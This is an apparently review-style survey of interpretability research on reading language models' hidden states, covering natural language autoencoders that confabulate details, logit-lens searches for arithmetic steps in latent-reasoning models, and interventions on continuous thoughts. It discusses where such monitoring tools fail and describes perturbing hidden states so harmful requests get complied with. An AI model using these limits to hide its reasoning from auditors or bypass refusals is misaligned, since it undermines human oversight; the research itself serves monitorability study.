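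These figures come from one small model and 20,000 documents. The verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 gives far more truthful descriptions, even though its reconstructions explain less of the variance (61%).

False details can also be informative. *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* examined an autoencoder for Qwen 3.6 27B whose descriptions contained names, numbers and quotations, about 90% of which had no support in the text. Replacing these details with others of the same kind lowered the explained share of variance by 0.219, compared with 0.072 for rewriting the topics and style. A description that has "James" where the text has "Mike" is wrong, but it may still help the reconstructor by indicating that the text contains an English man's name.

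Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The two results are compatible, since a false claim can carry some information but less than a true one. They also found the difference too noisy to judge single claims reliably.

Šekrst and Geld describe the underlying problem as the gap between identifying a state and describing it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this gap on one released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to turn descriptions into vectors and checking which vector was closest to the real state. The state's own description produced a closer vector than a description from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "copyright" for "trademark", the original was closer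 only 60.2% of the time.

This figure is an average over only 35 conversations, and its standard error of 6.7 points makes it hard to distinguish from chance. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original description was true. If the verbalizer had already invented the claim that the edit changed, there was no right answer, so the test may understate how informative the descriptions are.

However, the reconstructor had not learned a secret code. Denamganaï had another model reword the descriptions without changing their meaning, and this moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the reconstruction for a different conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French did little harm.

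### Restating the input or reading the thought

A description of a hidden state can be true without giving an auditor any new information. If a verbalizer recovers the text from the hidden state and comments on it, the auditor could have learned the same thing by reading the text.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Patchscopes and on latent interpretation tuning, which trains a model to answer questions about the hidden states of a whole text. The questions asked for simple facts, such as a country's currency. With Llama-3.1-8B, latent interpretation tuning averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also averaged 64% when given only the text and the question, with no hidden states. Such tests can't show that a verbalizer has extracted information beyond what is in the input.

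Li and colleagues then trained a model, but not the verbalizer, on invented people with invented attributes. Neither method recovered a single attribute from the model's states. They also tried the reverse, training only the verbalizer on the invented facts. The verbalizer then gave those facts 12–50% of the time, depending on the method and the attribute, so these answers had to come from its own training rather than the model's states.

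A natural language autoencoder starts from a copy of the model it describes, which reduces this mismatch, but it can still produce a plausible story from the input. Researchers tested the open autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 900 competition maths problems, which the models had to answer without writing any steps. On the 123 easiest problems, 76% of the descriptions of Gemma's states just before a correct answer contained at least a hint of relevant reasoning, but only 16% resembled a chain of thought. Before wrong answers, 14% contained a hint, and one of 78 resembled a chain of thought.

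These hints might not come from the model's reasoning. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make up descriptions from the problem statements alone, and the best of ten attempts reconstructed the states as well as a real description did. The autoencoders were also too imprecise for an auditor to rely on them for fine distinctions, such as whether a problem mentions 12 eggs or 15. When only a price changed in a problem about cans of soup, guessing the average state gave a smaller error than any of the three autoencoders, although Gemma's descriptions still reflected some of the change.

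Better evidence that verbalizers read more than the input comes from models trained to give hints about a word without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the same message to three such versions of each base model, so a verbalizer that only restated the text could not tell them apart. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's states from the trained model's and verbalizes the difference, which recovered the hidden word for most of the models.

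Verbalizers can also reveal knowledge that a model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of a student writing in English. They phrased each question in 32 ways and removed documents that gave the answer away. For almost every phrasing, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the document itself. The verbalizer may have worked out some of the answers itself, but it is built on the same model, which did worse when given the full text.

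An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions of its hidden states referred to the language well before the model wrote in it, and often before the text offered any plausible clue. This led them to suspect faulty training data, which they later confirmed independently of the descriptions by finding prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

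These successes mostly concern what information a hidden state contains. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions show how the model uses that information, by asking whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method raised it much. They suggest that a state may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They also cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

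### Giving the verbalizer more context

If missing context causes false guesses, researchers can supply more context. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer for Qwen3-8B the states from 28 layers at one position, instead of the state from a single layer. The verbalizer became better at detecting concepts the researchers had added to an early layer, and at finding secret words that were easiest to read in that layer.

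They then gave the verbalizer information from earlier positions, using a small attention layer to combine all the preceding states into one extra vector. This helped it identify the period of a book but made little difference on the other tests. One reason may be that the reconstructor still had to reproduce only the state at the current position, so training didn't reward the verbalizer for describing earlier material that didn't help with that.

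Another version of the verbalizer received the states at 12 neighbouring positions. On average, its descriptions contained a run of 11.2 tokens copied word for word from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary verbalizer. Copying is effective because a reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the text, without any description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full autoencoder. Bazzani and Mossing saw no clear harm to most of their test results, but more context makes it easier for a verbalizer to restate the input.

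All of these additions come from the preceding context. They don't indicate which question the model will be given next, so the verbalizer still can't identify which part of the state the model will use.

### Rewarding accurate statements

Another repair adds a reward for accuracy. *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* describes a simple version, in which a program searches the text for each name and number in a description and gives a higher reward when it finds a larger share of them. Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, while the variance explained stayed at about 41–42%, so the verbalizer could become more accurate without losing information. But the result comes from one model, and exact matching doesn't check whether a description uses a name correctly.

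Bazzani and Mossing instead used a language model as the judge. It compared each description with the text and several likely continuations, rewarding specific true claims and penalizing false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. For example, its description of a Korean language event at a university became an "academic event or presentation announcement" with possible "language or cultural participation". When they used the reward only for the last 50 steps, the claims became considerably more accurate and only slightly vaguer, but the verbalizer became somewhat worse at detecting concepts the researchers had added to the states.

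Both rewards are based on a description's claims about the text. Bazzani and Mossing instructed their judge to ignore claims about the model's inner state, because the judge couldn't verify them. A verbalizer could therefore score well by summarizing the input accurately while remaining just as unreliable about the model's inner state. Auditors might even trust it more, since it would make fewer of the errors they can easily catch.

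Denamganaï proposes training the autoencoder to tell true descriptions from similar false ones, which the reconstruction objective does not require. Researchers can automatically produce pairs of true and false statements about the text, but to do the same for a model's plans or beliefs, they would first need to know which description was true.

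## Recovering the steps of models that reason in vectors

A translation of a hidden state is easier to check when researchers already know what the state should contain. For example, if a model solves a maths problem without writing anything, researchers can look for the steps of a written solution in the model's continuous thoughts, which are the hidden states it feeds back to itself in place of words.

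In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) did this for more than a thousand problems. They used versions of Coconut and CODI built on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, each with six continuous thoughts per problem. The arithmetic problems come from GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K with solutions written as bare equations. Two other datasets, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, test logic with invented words. A problem might state, among many irrelevant facts, that Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus. The model has to work out that Tom is a zhorpus.

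### Tasks that don't need the vectors

Before trying to read the continuous thoughts, Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether the models needed them. They stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five thoughts and compared the model's answer with the one it gave after all six. On the logic problems, the answer was almost always the same even with no thoughts. Models trained to write out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their written steps on the same problems. On arithmetic, the latent models' answers settled after 23% to 69% of the thoughts on average, depending on the model.

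Another test replaced every thought with the average thought at that position, which removes anything specific to the problem. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points on the logic problems but fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points on arithmetic.

This was unexpected because Coconut had seemed to do best on ProsQA, where its GPT-2 version solved 98% of the problems, compared with 74% for a model that wrote out its reasoning. Hao and colleagues had suggested that Coconut's thoughts explore several paths at once. To find the source of the advantage, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, in writing or through continuous thoughts. With training held equal, direct answers were exactly as accurate as Coconut's on both logic datasets and within 0.4 points of CODI's. The advantage over direct answers therefore probably came from training on written solutions. In every PrOntoQA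 problem, a model could also reach the right answer by counting words and moving at each step to the category that the question mentions most often.

These logic tasks can't test a translator, because when a thought from ProsQA comes out as gibberish, the translator may have failed or the thought may contain nothing that matters. So Dilgren and Wiegreffe used only the arithmetic problems for the rest of their work.

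Even there, the thoughts contribute less than the original comparisons implied. Among the models that could answer in all three ways, CODI on GPT-2 scored 5.9 points higher with continuous thoughts than with direct answers. Both versions of Coconut changed by less than one point, and CODI on Llama scored 2.4 points lower. An earlier experiment with the same kind of control, however, found a gain of 4.9 points for CODI on Llama.

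### Searching for a known solution

In one of the arithmetic problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and the task is to find how long she took to solve 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

Coconut on GPT-2 answered 70 without writing any of this. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to seven of its last-layer states, one at the marker that opens the latent reasoning and one at each of the six thoughts. They kept the ten highest-scoring tokens for each state.

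| State | Some of its ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10, 30 |
| 2 | 30, 20, 300 |
| 3 | "whereas", "plus" |
| 4 | 5, 8, 20 |
| 5 | 40, 44, 4 |
| 6 | 30, 332 |
| 7 | 70, 74, 370 |

The whole solution is there, in order. But seven lists of ten tokens offer plenty of material to anyone who knows what to look for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe turned the search into a fixed rule. Let $T(p)$ be the ten highest-scoring tokens at position $p$. A solution counts as found if every number $n$ in it can take a position $p(n)$ such that

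$$n \in T(p(n)) \quad \text{and} \quad p(a) < p(c) \ \text{ whenever } a \text{ is used to calculate } c$$

In Carmen's problem, 3 and 10 come before 30, 5 and 8 come before 40, and 30 and 40 come before 70. The search works backwards from the answer. It ignores the operations because signs such as "+" and "×" rarely appear in the readings. Many problems have more than one correct solution, so the search also accepts alternatives from a companion dataset, giving each problem between one and ten solutions.

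When a step could also take its starting numbers from the question, the search found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of wrong answers. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions of the same length from other problems. The search found at least one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists of ten tokens are not broad enough to match just any solution.

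The control somewhat exaggerates the contrast. A solution to another problem usually ends in a different answer, so it fails the first check regardless of what the thoughts contain. Similarly, for about half of the wrong answers, the correct answer wasn't among the ten tokens at the answer position, so the search ended immediately. Part of the gap between right and wrong answers therefore arises at the answer position rather than in the thoughts before it.

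The results depend heavily on letting steps use numbers from the question. When every number had to come from the vectors, the share of correct answers with a complete solution fell from 93% to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 65–71% to 8–17% for the other three models. Their thoughts usually contained the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them.

A likely reason is that the model doesn't need to copy the 5 and the 8 into a thought, because attention can retrieve them from the question. Shen and colleagues had seen signs of this in CODI, where the thoughts attended to the numbers needed for a step. If so, these models' vectors alone are an incomplete record, like the state that carries "12" while "eggs" stays at an earlier word. This hardly matters for sums, since an auditor who has the question can try every combination of its numbers and see which one gives 40.

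The missing operations can matter more. Another problem asks how much money Bailey had at the start if she receives \$5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with \$100. Coconut on GPT-2 answered 140 instead of 60, which ranked sixth among its predictions for the answer. Its thoughts contained the correct intermediate result, 40, but the model had apparently added it to 100 instead of subtracting it. A list containing 100 and 40 fits both calculations, so it doesn't show which one the model did.

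The search also misses some solutions. In one problem, Rani has ten more crabs than Monic, who has four fewer than Bo, and Bo has 40. The written solution adds Monic's 36 to Bo's 40 to get 76, then adds Rani's 46. Coconut's thoughts contained 36 and 46 but no 76, possibly because it added all three numbers at once. In a problem about watermelons, "30%" appeared in the thoughts as 30, while the written solution required both 30 and 100. For this reason, Dilgren and Wiegreffe regard their figures as a lower bound.

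### Changing the question to check a reading

An auditor usually has no written solution to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's other method, which they call forward chaining, does without one. It takes the highest-scoring whole number at a position as the result of a step and lists the calculations that could have produced it, using numbers from the question and from earlier thoughts. It then tests each candidate by editing the question. Suppose the candidate is $r = a \circ b$, where $\circ$ is an arithmetic operation. If the question now has $a'$ in place of $a$, the reading at the same position should become

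$$r' = a' \circ b$$

In one problem, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. One of the model's thoughts gives the reading 17, which suggests the step 22 − 5. The reading changed to 18 when Ali had 23 medals, to 16 when Izzy had 6 fewer, and to 16 when Ali had 21. All three readings matched the suggested subtraction. The model's final answer was right in only one of the three edited problems, so the method can confirm an intermediate step even when a later one goes wrong.

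In this case, the dependence of a state on its context helps the auditor. The auditor reads the state with the plain logit lens, using the same fixed vocabulary throughout, then varies the preceding text and checks whether the reading changes as expected if the model is performing a particular step. A 17 that appeared by accident would be unlikely to change to 18 and 16 when that step should give those results.

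Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the method to 460 problems in which every number was different and fitted into one token. They counted a chain of reasoning as verified if every step passed. The results below are for correct answers by Coconut on GPT-2.

| Checks each step had to pass | Correct answers with a verified chain |
|---|---|
| At least 1 of 3 | 93% |
| At least 2 of 3 | 84% |
| All 3 | 67% |

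The test in the first row is easy to pass, because the method keeps trying candidates until one passes, and a single match can be luck. The test in the last row may be too strict, since a model can miscalculate an edited problem or solve it in a different order. The share of verified chains was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers than for correct ones, so a chain that can't be verified is some evidence that the answer is unreliable.

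CODI's results differed by no more than 8 points between GPT-2 and Llama, while Coconut's were as much as 49 points lower on Llama, the larger model. Larger models may be harder to read, but Coconut on Llama also relied least on its thoughts. Replacing them with averages lowered its accuracy by only 5.8 points, compared with 25 or more for the other three models, and its answers settled earliest. It probably did much of its arithmetic while processing the question, which would leave less to recover from the thoughts. An auditor who read only the thoughts would miss that arithmetic even if they translated the thoughts correctly.

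Forward chaining works only if a given thought performs the same step when the numbers change. In December 2025, researchers found this regularity in CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. They filled 20 problem templates with different numbers. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members, recruits 5 more and then has each member recruit 2 others. The logit lens showed the first intermediate result, 8, at the third of the model's seven latent states and the second, 16, at the fifth. Most of the other states were hard to interpret. The final answer, 24, didn't appear in any of them because the written solutions used in training left out the last step. The intermediate results were prominent even when the model answered wrongly. Swapping vectors between problems affected the answers, which is some evidence that the model used these results.

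CODI on GPT-2 tends to alternate between thoughts that hold a result and thoughts that don't, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw no such pattern in Coconut. Researchers therefore have to work out what each thought does separately for each model.

### A looped model whose readings depend on the lens

Huginn, the looped model, was not trained to match its loops to written steps. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched it for intermediate results. They gave it simple arithmetic problems such as "(9 + 8) * 2", told it to answer immediately and let it run 16 loops. They read the hidden state after each of the four blocks in every loop.

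They compared the logit lens with a second tool, the coda lens, which first sends a state through Huginn's final blocks, the coda $C$:

$$\text{coda lens}(s) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(C(\text{norm}(s)))\big)$$

The two tools gave very different readings of the same vectors.

| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First block of a loop | "5", "3", "1", "answer" | "answer", "answers", "clarification" |
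| Fourth block of a loop | "inc", "unity", "friendships" | "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

With the coda lens, nearly all the top readings after the fourth block could begin a number, but with the logit lens almost none could. The logit lens worked better in the first block. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth block is unusual because its output can go to either the next loop or the final blocks and has to suit both.

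This kind of context dependence comes from differences in how each block stores information, not from the surrounding text, since the question was the same for both tools. An auditor always knows which block a state came from and can choose the right lens once someone has worked out which lens suits which block. But an auditor who had tried only the logit lens on the fourth block would have concluded that the state contained no numbers.

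Lu and colleagues used the more suitable lens for each block to check whether Huginn reaches intermediate results before final answers. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works step by step should show 6 in an earlier loop than 7. They selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and that had single-digit results, and tracked how highly the intermediate result and the final answer ranked. Both rose together in the first few loops, with the final answer usually ranked higher. In most examples their order reversed around the sixth loop, possibly because the model was revising its answer, but there was no clear progression from the intermediate result to the final answer.

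Huginn may have been doing few or none of the steps. It got only 19% of these small sums right. On GSM8K, when told to answer without written reasoning, it solved 4.9% with 32 loops and no more with 256. With written reasoning, it solved 24.9% under the stricter scoring method. The possibility that it skipped the steps makes Huginn a weak test of whether hidden steps are readable, as the logic tasks were for Coconut.

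Newer work suggests that the tools were also part of the problem. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applied the Jacobian lens to Huginn. When the lens measured effects on the model's final state, as it does in ordinary transformers, it failed for most of the loops, because effects over that distance largely cancel out when averaged. When it measured effects on a state no more than about two loops ahead, concepts were readable throughout the 16 loops. Lenses fitted separately for different loops were also almost identical (similarity 0.9991, where 1 is the maximum), provided they measured effects equally far ahead. Because the loops share their weights, one dictionary can work for all of them, even though the hidden state changes each time.

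Readable concepts show that a failed search with one lens is poor evidence that a state is unreadable, though they aren't the ordered steps that Lu and colleagues were looking for. Wang and Reid also warn of the opposite error, which is to mistake a lens's output for a reading of the state. A lens aimed further ahead than it can reach still outputs tokens, but these no longer reflect the state.

Huginn may be atypical of looped models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds no recognizable stages of processing in Huginn, whereas several other looped models go through stages much like those of ordinary transformers.

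### What makes the steps readable

Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that they may have succeeded in recovering the steps because Coconut and CODI were trained on written solutions. This training gives both models an easy way to reach the answer, by using the same numbers as those solutions.

The looped model Ouro shows that a model's readability can closely follow its training. ByteDance trained it to predict the next word from the state at the end of each of its four loops, and Wang and Reid found that the plain logit lens works well at exactly those points. At the ends of the first three loops, the lens's top token matched the model's final choice up to 92% of the time. One layer before the end of the last loop, it matched only 71% of the time. Between those points, Ouro stores concepts in another form. Given "the currency used in the country shaped like a boot", it represented "Italy" in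 both the second and third loops, but a lens that worked within a loop could not follow the concept from one loop into the next. Ouro seems to convert its conclusions into a word-like state at the end of each loop and then encode them anew.

Earlier training on ordinary text matters as well. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, compared Coconut on GPT-2 with a small two-layer Coconut model trained from scratch. They measured how widely the logit lens spreads its probabilities $p_k$ over the vocabulary:

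$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

For GPT-2 this entropy was close to zero in every layer, so each thought pointed to a single token almost as firmly as a written word would. The thoughts of the model trained from scratch were more spread out than the states of a model that writes its reasoning. Shallow models trained from scratch also lost much more accuracy on ProsQA without their thoughts, and according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's account of this work, these models explored several paths at once. Such a thought may represent many possibilities, so a list of its top tokens is likely to be a poorer summary of it.

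Written solutions don't guarantee readable steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on chains of calculations in which each value depends on the one before:

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

"Mod 50" means taking the remainder after dividing by 50. With two such operations, the logit lens showed the intermediate value at all six thoughts, with average probabilities between 36% and 71%. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number, the models became less accurate and the intermediate values were weak or missing, although the training still included every written step.

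They attribute this to how much information each calculation lets a model discard. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of what came before no longer matters. When the divisor is prime, multiplying by anything except zero keeps every possibility distinct, so the model has to preserve far more information in the same six vectors. The model lost much of its ability to solve the problem when the steps disappeared, so it wasn't reasoning well in an unreadable form.

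Stronger supervision of each thought has had mixed results. SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI, adds a decoder that learns to write out each step of the solution from the matching thought. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested it on maths problems and everyday multiple-choice questions. For maths, the decoder and the logit lens often gave numbers from the correct calculation, though the decoder's output was noisy and repetitive. For the everyday questions, the decoder turned every thought into an empty phrase beginning with "People", and the logit lens did no better. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger supervision makes a model less likely to take shortcuts, but its thoughts hold fewer alternative paths.

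Ferreira and colleagues point out that models answer the everyday questions just as well without their thoughts, so those thoughts may have been empty. The results on these questions therefore don't establish that thoughts are readable only in arithmetic. Outside arithmetic, these experiments include no task on which models clearly need their thoughts and researchers know which steps to expect.

Arithmetic also suits the tools unusually well. Small whole numbers are single tokens, each step has one correct result, and there are only four operations to try. Forward chaining requires all three properties, and each step must also depend on a number in the question that researchers can change. If a step draws only on what the model already knows, such as the capital of a country, researchers have nothing to edit. A plan to deceive a user would also lack a short list of possible operations to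 try.

The effect of size is harder to judge, because the largest model in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments has about a billion parameters. In three of the four models, the ten highest-scoring tokens typically cover at least 90% of the probability. In the fourth, CODI on Llama, it takes about 5,000 tokens to cover as much, though the top whole number is still usually the right one. This spread could be a sign of trouble in larger models, but Coconut on the same base model doesn't have it, so size alone can't be the cause.

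Of the three factors, training on written solutions has the most evidence behind it, but nobody has isolated its effect. That would require two models that solve the same problems equally well through their thoughts, one trained with written steps and one without. At this scale, no model of the second kind exists yet, since Coconut gained nothing from its thoughts when Hao and colleagues trained it without written steps.

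## Whether the recovered steps are the ones the model uses

A continuous thought that the logit lens translates as "40" contains that number, but the model may reach its answer another way and never use it. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) measured the gap between what a thought contains and what the model uses, in a model built on Llama-3.2-1B. The model generates a thought made of eight vectors and answers from it, while a separate decoder can write the same thought out as a solution. In one version, the decoder's solutions reached the right answer on 61.3% of GSM8K problems, while the model answered 50.7% correctly. Part of this difference comes from the decoder, which writes token by token and can turn a slightly faulty thought into a proper solution, but some thoughts contained a correct solution that the model failed to use.

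Three groups changed continuous thoughts to see whether the model's answer would change, and reached different conclusions. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call the thoughts placeholders that encode little reasoning. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe them as faithful, steerable records of reasoning steps. Aswal and colleagues found that how much the thoughts influence the answer varies with the task and the model.

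### Readable numbers in control models

Aswal and colleagues trained Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, along with two controls. One control replaces the thoughts with fixed "pause" vectors, so the model never feeds a hidden state back to itself. The other keeps Coconut's feedback but draws 30% of the training steps from a stage other than the scheduled one.

The researchers applied the logit lens at seven latent positions and counted how often it showed an intermediate result from the written solution. In a separate test, they removed the thoughts and measured accuracy again. The table shows the arithmetic results in percent.

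| Model | Positions showing an intermediate result | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 45.4 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut, GPT-2 | 42.1 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause vectors, GPT-2 | 62.1 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, Llama | 72.5 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut, Llama | 9.0 | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| CODI, Llama | 30.2 | 44.6 | 23.5 |
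| Pause vectors, Llama | 58.2 | 26.8 | 3.9 |

Readable intermediate results are poor evidence that a model computed them by feeding its thoughts back. Of the models built on GPT-2, the one with pause vectors showed the most intermediate results but had the lowest accuracy. A Llama model with no training on these problems solved only 7.7% of them, yet it showed intermediate results at 30.7% of the positions, about as often as CODI.

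This comparison is about where the numbers come from, but an auditor mainly needs to know whether the model uses them. The pause-vector model on Llama had no feedback, yet it lost most of its accuracy without its extra positions, so it relied on them.

### Ways to change a hidden state

The simplest change is to remove a thought, by skipping it or setting its numbers to zero. If the answer changes, it depended on something at that position, but the test doesn't show what. A perturbation, which shifts the vector slightly, can be more specific if researchers choose the direction.

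Swapping replaces a thought vector with one the model produced on another problem. Researchers can predict the answer the new vector should lead to if the model uses it. But the swap also brings in everything else that vector contains.

Researchers can also change only part of a vector. Let the columns of $B$ be a set of directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The part of $h$ that lies along them is $BB^\top h$, and researchers can scale it by a factor $\alpha$:

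$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,BB^\top h$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 projects the directions out, and setting it above 1 amplifies them. If projecting them out changes more answers than projecting out the same number of random directions, the model depends on that part of the vector. Amplifying a direction or adding a new one is a form of steering. Steering shows that a state can change the answer, but the model may not normally use it that way.

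### When a model can do without its thoughts

Like Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Aswal and colleagues found that Coconut hardly needs its thoughts on ProsQA. Removing them lowered its accuracy on GPT-2 from 98.0% to 97.8%. The model may still use the thoughts when they are present, because the question remains in the input and the model may have another way to answer it without them.

The same problem arises in models that reason about images in vectors. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) replaced these vectors with vectors from a blank image, vectors from an example with a different answer, or noise of the same size. The accuracy of one model, UniVLR, changed by at most half a percentage point. The model still had the original image and question, so the test shows that it didn't need the vectors, but they may still have influenced its answers.

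The mixed-stage Coconut on GPT-2 shows how misleading it can be to remove a model's latent thoughts. Without them, it solved 184 problems that it had got wrong with them, and failed only 74 that it had got right. This may be because its training kept including the earlier stages, where it wrote out some or all of its steps, so it went back to written reasoning when it had no thoughts. Its accuracy without thoughts was 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of a model trained to write out its reasoning throughout.

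Yet this model did use its thoughts when it had them. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in which a small change to a thought would most affect the model's error on the correct answer. For the mixed-stage model, these spanned about 122 of the 768 dimensions. Projecting them out lowered accuracy from 30.8% to 9.9%, far below the model's accuracy with no thoughts at all. Projecting out the same number of random directions lowered it only to 28.9%.

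In the standard Coconut on GPT-2, projecting out the influential directions lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while projecting out random directions lowered it only to 34.6%. The effect was smaller in CODI, where accuracy fell from 41.8% to 35.7%. The influential directions also changed from one thought to the next. Their average overlap between neighbouring thoughts was 0.51 in Coconut and 0.27 in CODI, on a scale where 1 means that they coincide. A tool that checked the same directions in every thought would often miss the influential ones.

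This method finds the influential directions in a thought but doesn't put them into words. Aswal and colleagues suggest testing whether tools like the Jacobian lens could describe them.

### Perturbing latent and written steps

Zhang and colleagues compared continuous thoughts with written steps in four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on the PrOntoQA logic problems, either to write out its reasoning or to use five continuous thoughts, as in Coconut. They then tested the models on harmful requests.

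For each layer, they fitted a probe that estimates the probability $P$ that a hidden state belongs to a harmful request. They looked for the smallest change that would bring this probability down to a threshold $P_0$:

$$\min_{\epsilon,\, v}\ |\epsilon| \quad \text{such that} \quad P(h + \epsilon v) \le P_0, \quad \lVert v \rVert = 1$$

If the model relies on this part of its state, it should treat the request as harmless and comply. Changing the written steps worked 50% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 58% in Llama 2 7B. Changing the continuous thoughts worked 5% of the time in Llama 3 8B and never in Llama 2 7B. The rates were much closer in Qwen 2.5 7B, at 11.9% for the written steps and 9.6% for the continuous thoughts.

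A test of personality gave a similar result. Changing the written steps of Llama 3 8B raised the share of replies with the intended personality from 26% to 100%, while changing its latent thoughts raised it from 3% to 3.75%.

These results are weak evidence that continuous thoughts are placeholders in general. The models learned to use them on logic problems, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that similar models can solve those problems without them. Nothing in that training would lead a model to store a judgement about harm or personality in its thoughts. Also, a written chain usually has many more than five tokens, so changing all of it is a larger intervention than changing all the continuous thoughts.

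The probes could be another weak point. Zhang and colleagues appear to have fitted them to states at the end of the user's instructions. If the model represents harm differently in a continuous thought, the change would be in the wrong direction and might have no effect even if the thought contained information about harm.

They also found that Coconut models learn shortcuts. When option C was the correct answer to about 75% of the multiple-choice questions in training, about 70% of a model's wrong answers on a balanced test were C, compared with roughly 30% when the training data didn't have this bias. A model that has learned such a shortcut can answer with little use of its continuous thoughts. But the experiment didn't include a matching model trained to write out its reasoning, so it doesn't show that continuous thoughts caused the reliance on shortcuts.

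### Steering a thought towards an answer

Chang and colleagues first checked what the latent thoughts contain, using Coconut and CODI on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. A linear map could turn the thoughts into states that resembled those of written steps, and the output layer's top token for a thought matched the written step 38% of the time.

They then edited the second of six thoughts. One edit rotated it towards a thought from a similar problem in the training data. The other moved the thought $z_2$ a small distance in the direction that most increases the probability of the correct answer:

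$$z_2' = z_2 - \eta\,\lVert z_2 \rVert\,\frac{\nabla L}{\lVert \nabla L \rVert}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on that answer, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The rotation changed 21.5% of the answers and the step changed 24.1%. Various edits of this kind also improved accuracy on maths and everyday reasoning by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

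The edits show that a small change to one thought can affect the answer. They are weaker evidence of what the thought means, because the second edit uses whichever direction favours the answer, even if it doesn't correspond to a reasoning step. Almost any state that influences the output has such a direction.

Chang and colleagues report no comparison with random edits of the same size, and results from Aswal and colleagues show that this comparison matters. When they amplified the influential directions of Coconut's thoughts on GPT-2 by a factor of 1.5, 16.1% of the arithmetic answers changed, compared with 10.7% for random directions. At a factor of 10, amplifying random directions changed more answers (79.9%) than amplifying the influential ones (65.7%). When steering is strong, a changed answer may therefore show only that the intervention disrupted the model.

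On ProsQA, by contrast, amplifying the influential directions a hundredfold changed 34.4% of Coconut's answers, while amplifying random directions changed only 1.2%. Projecting out the influential directions did not change accuracy. The thoughts could therefore influence the answer, but the model normally answered just as well without that influence.

### Moving thoughts between problems

Zhang and colleagues also swapped reasoning between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Swapping written steps changed 53% to 75% of the answers, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 percentage points. Swapping continuous thoughts changed 8% to 23% of the answers, and accuracy never fell by more than 3.4 points.

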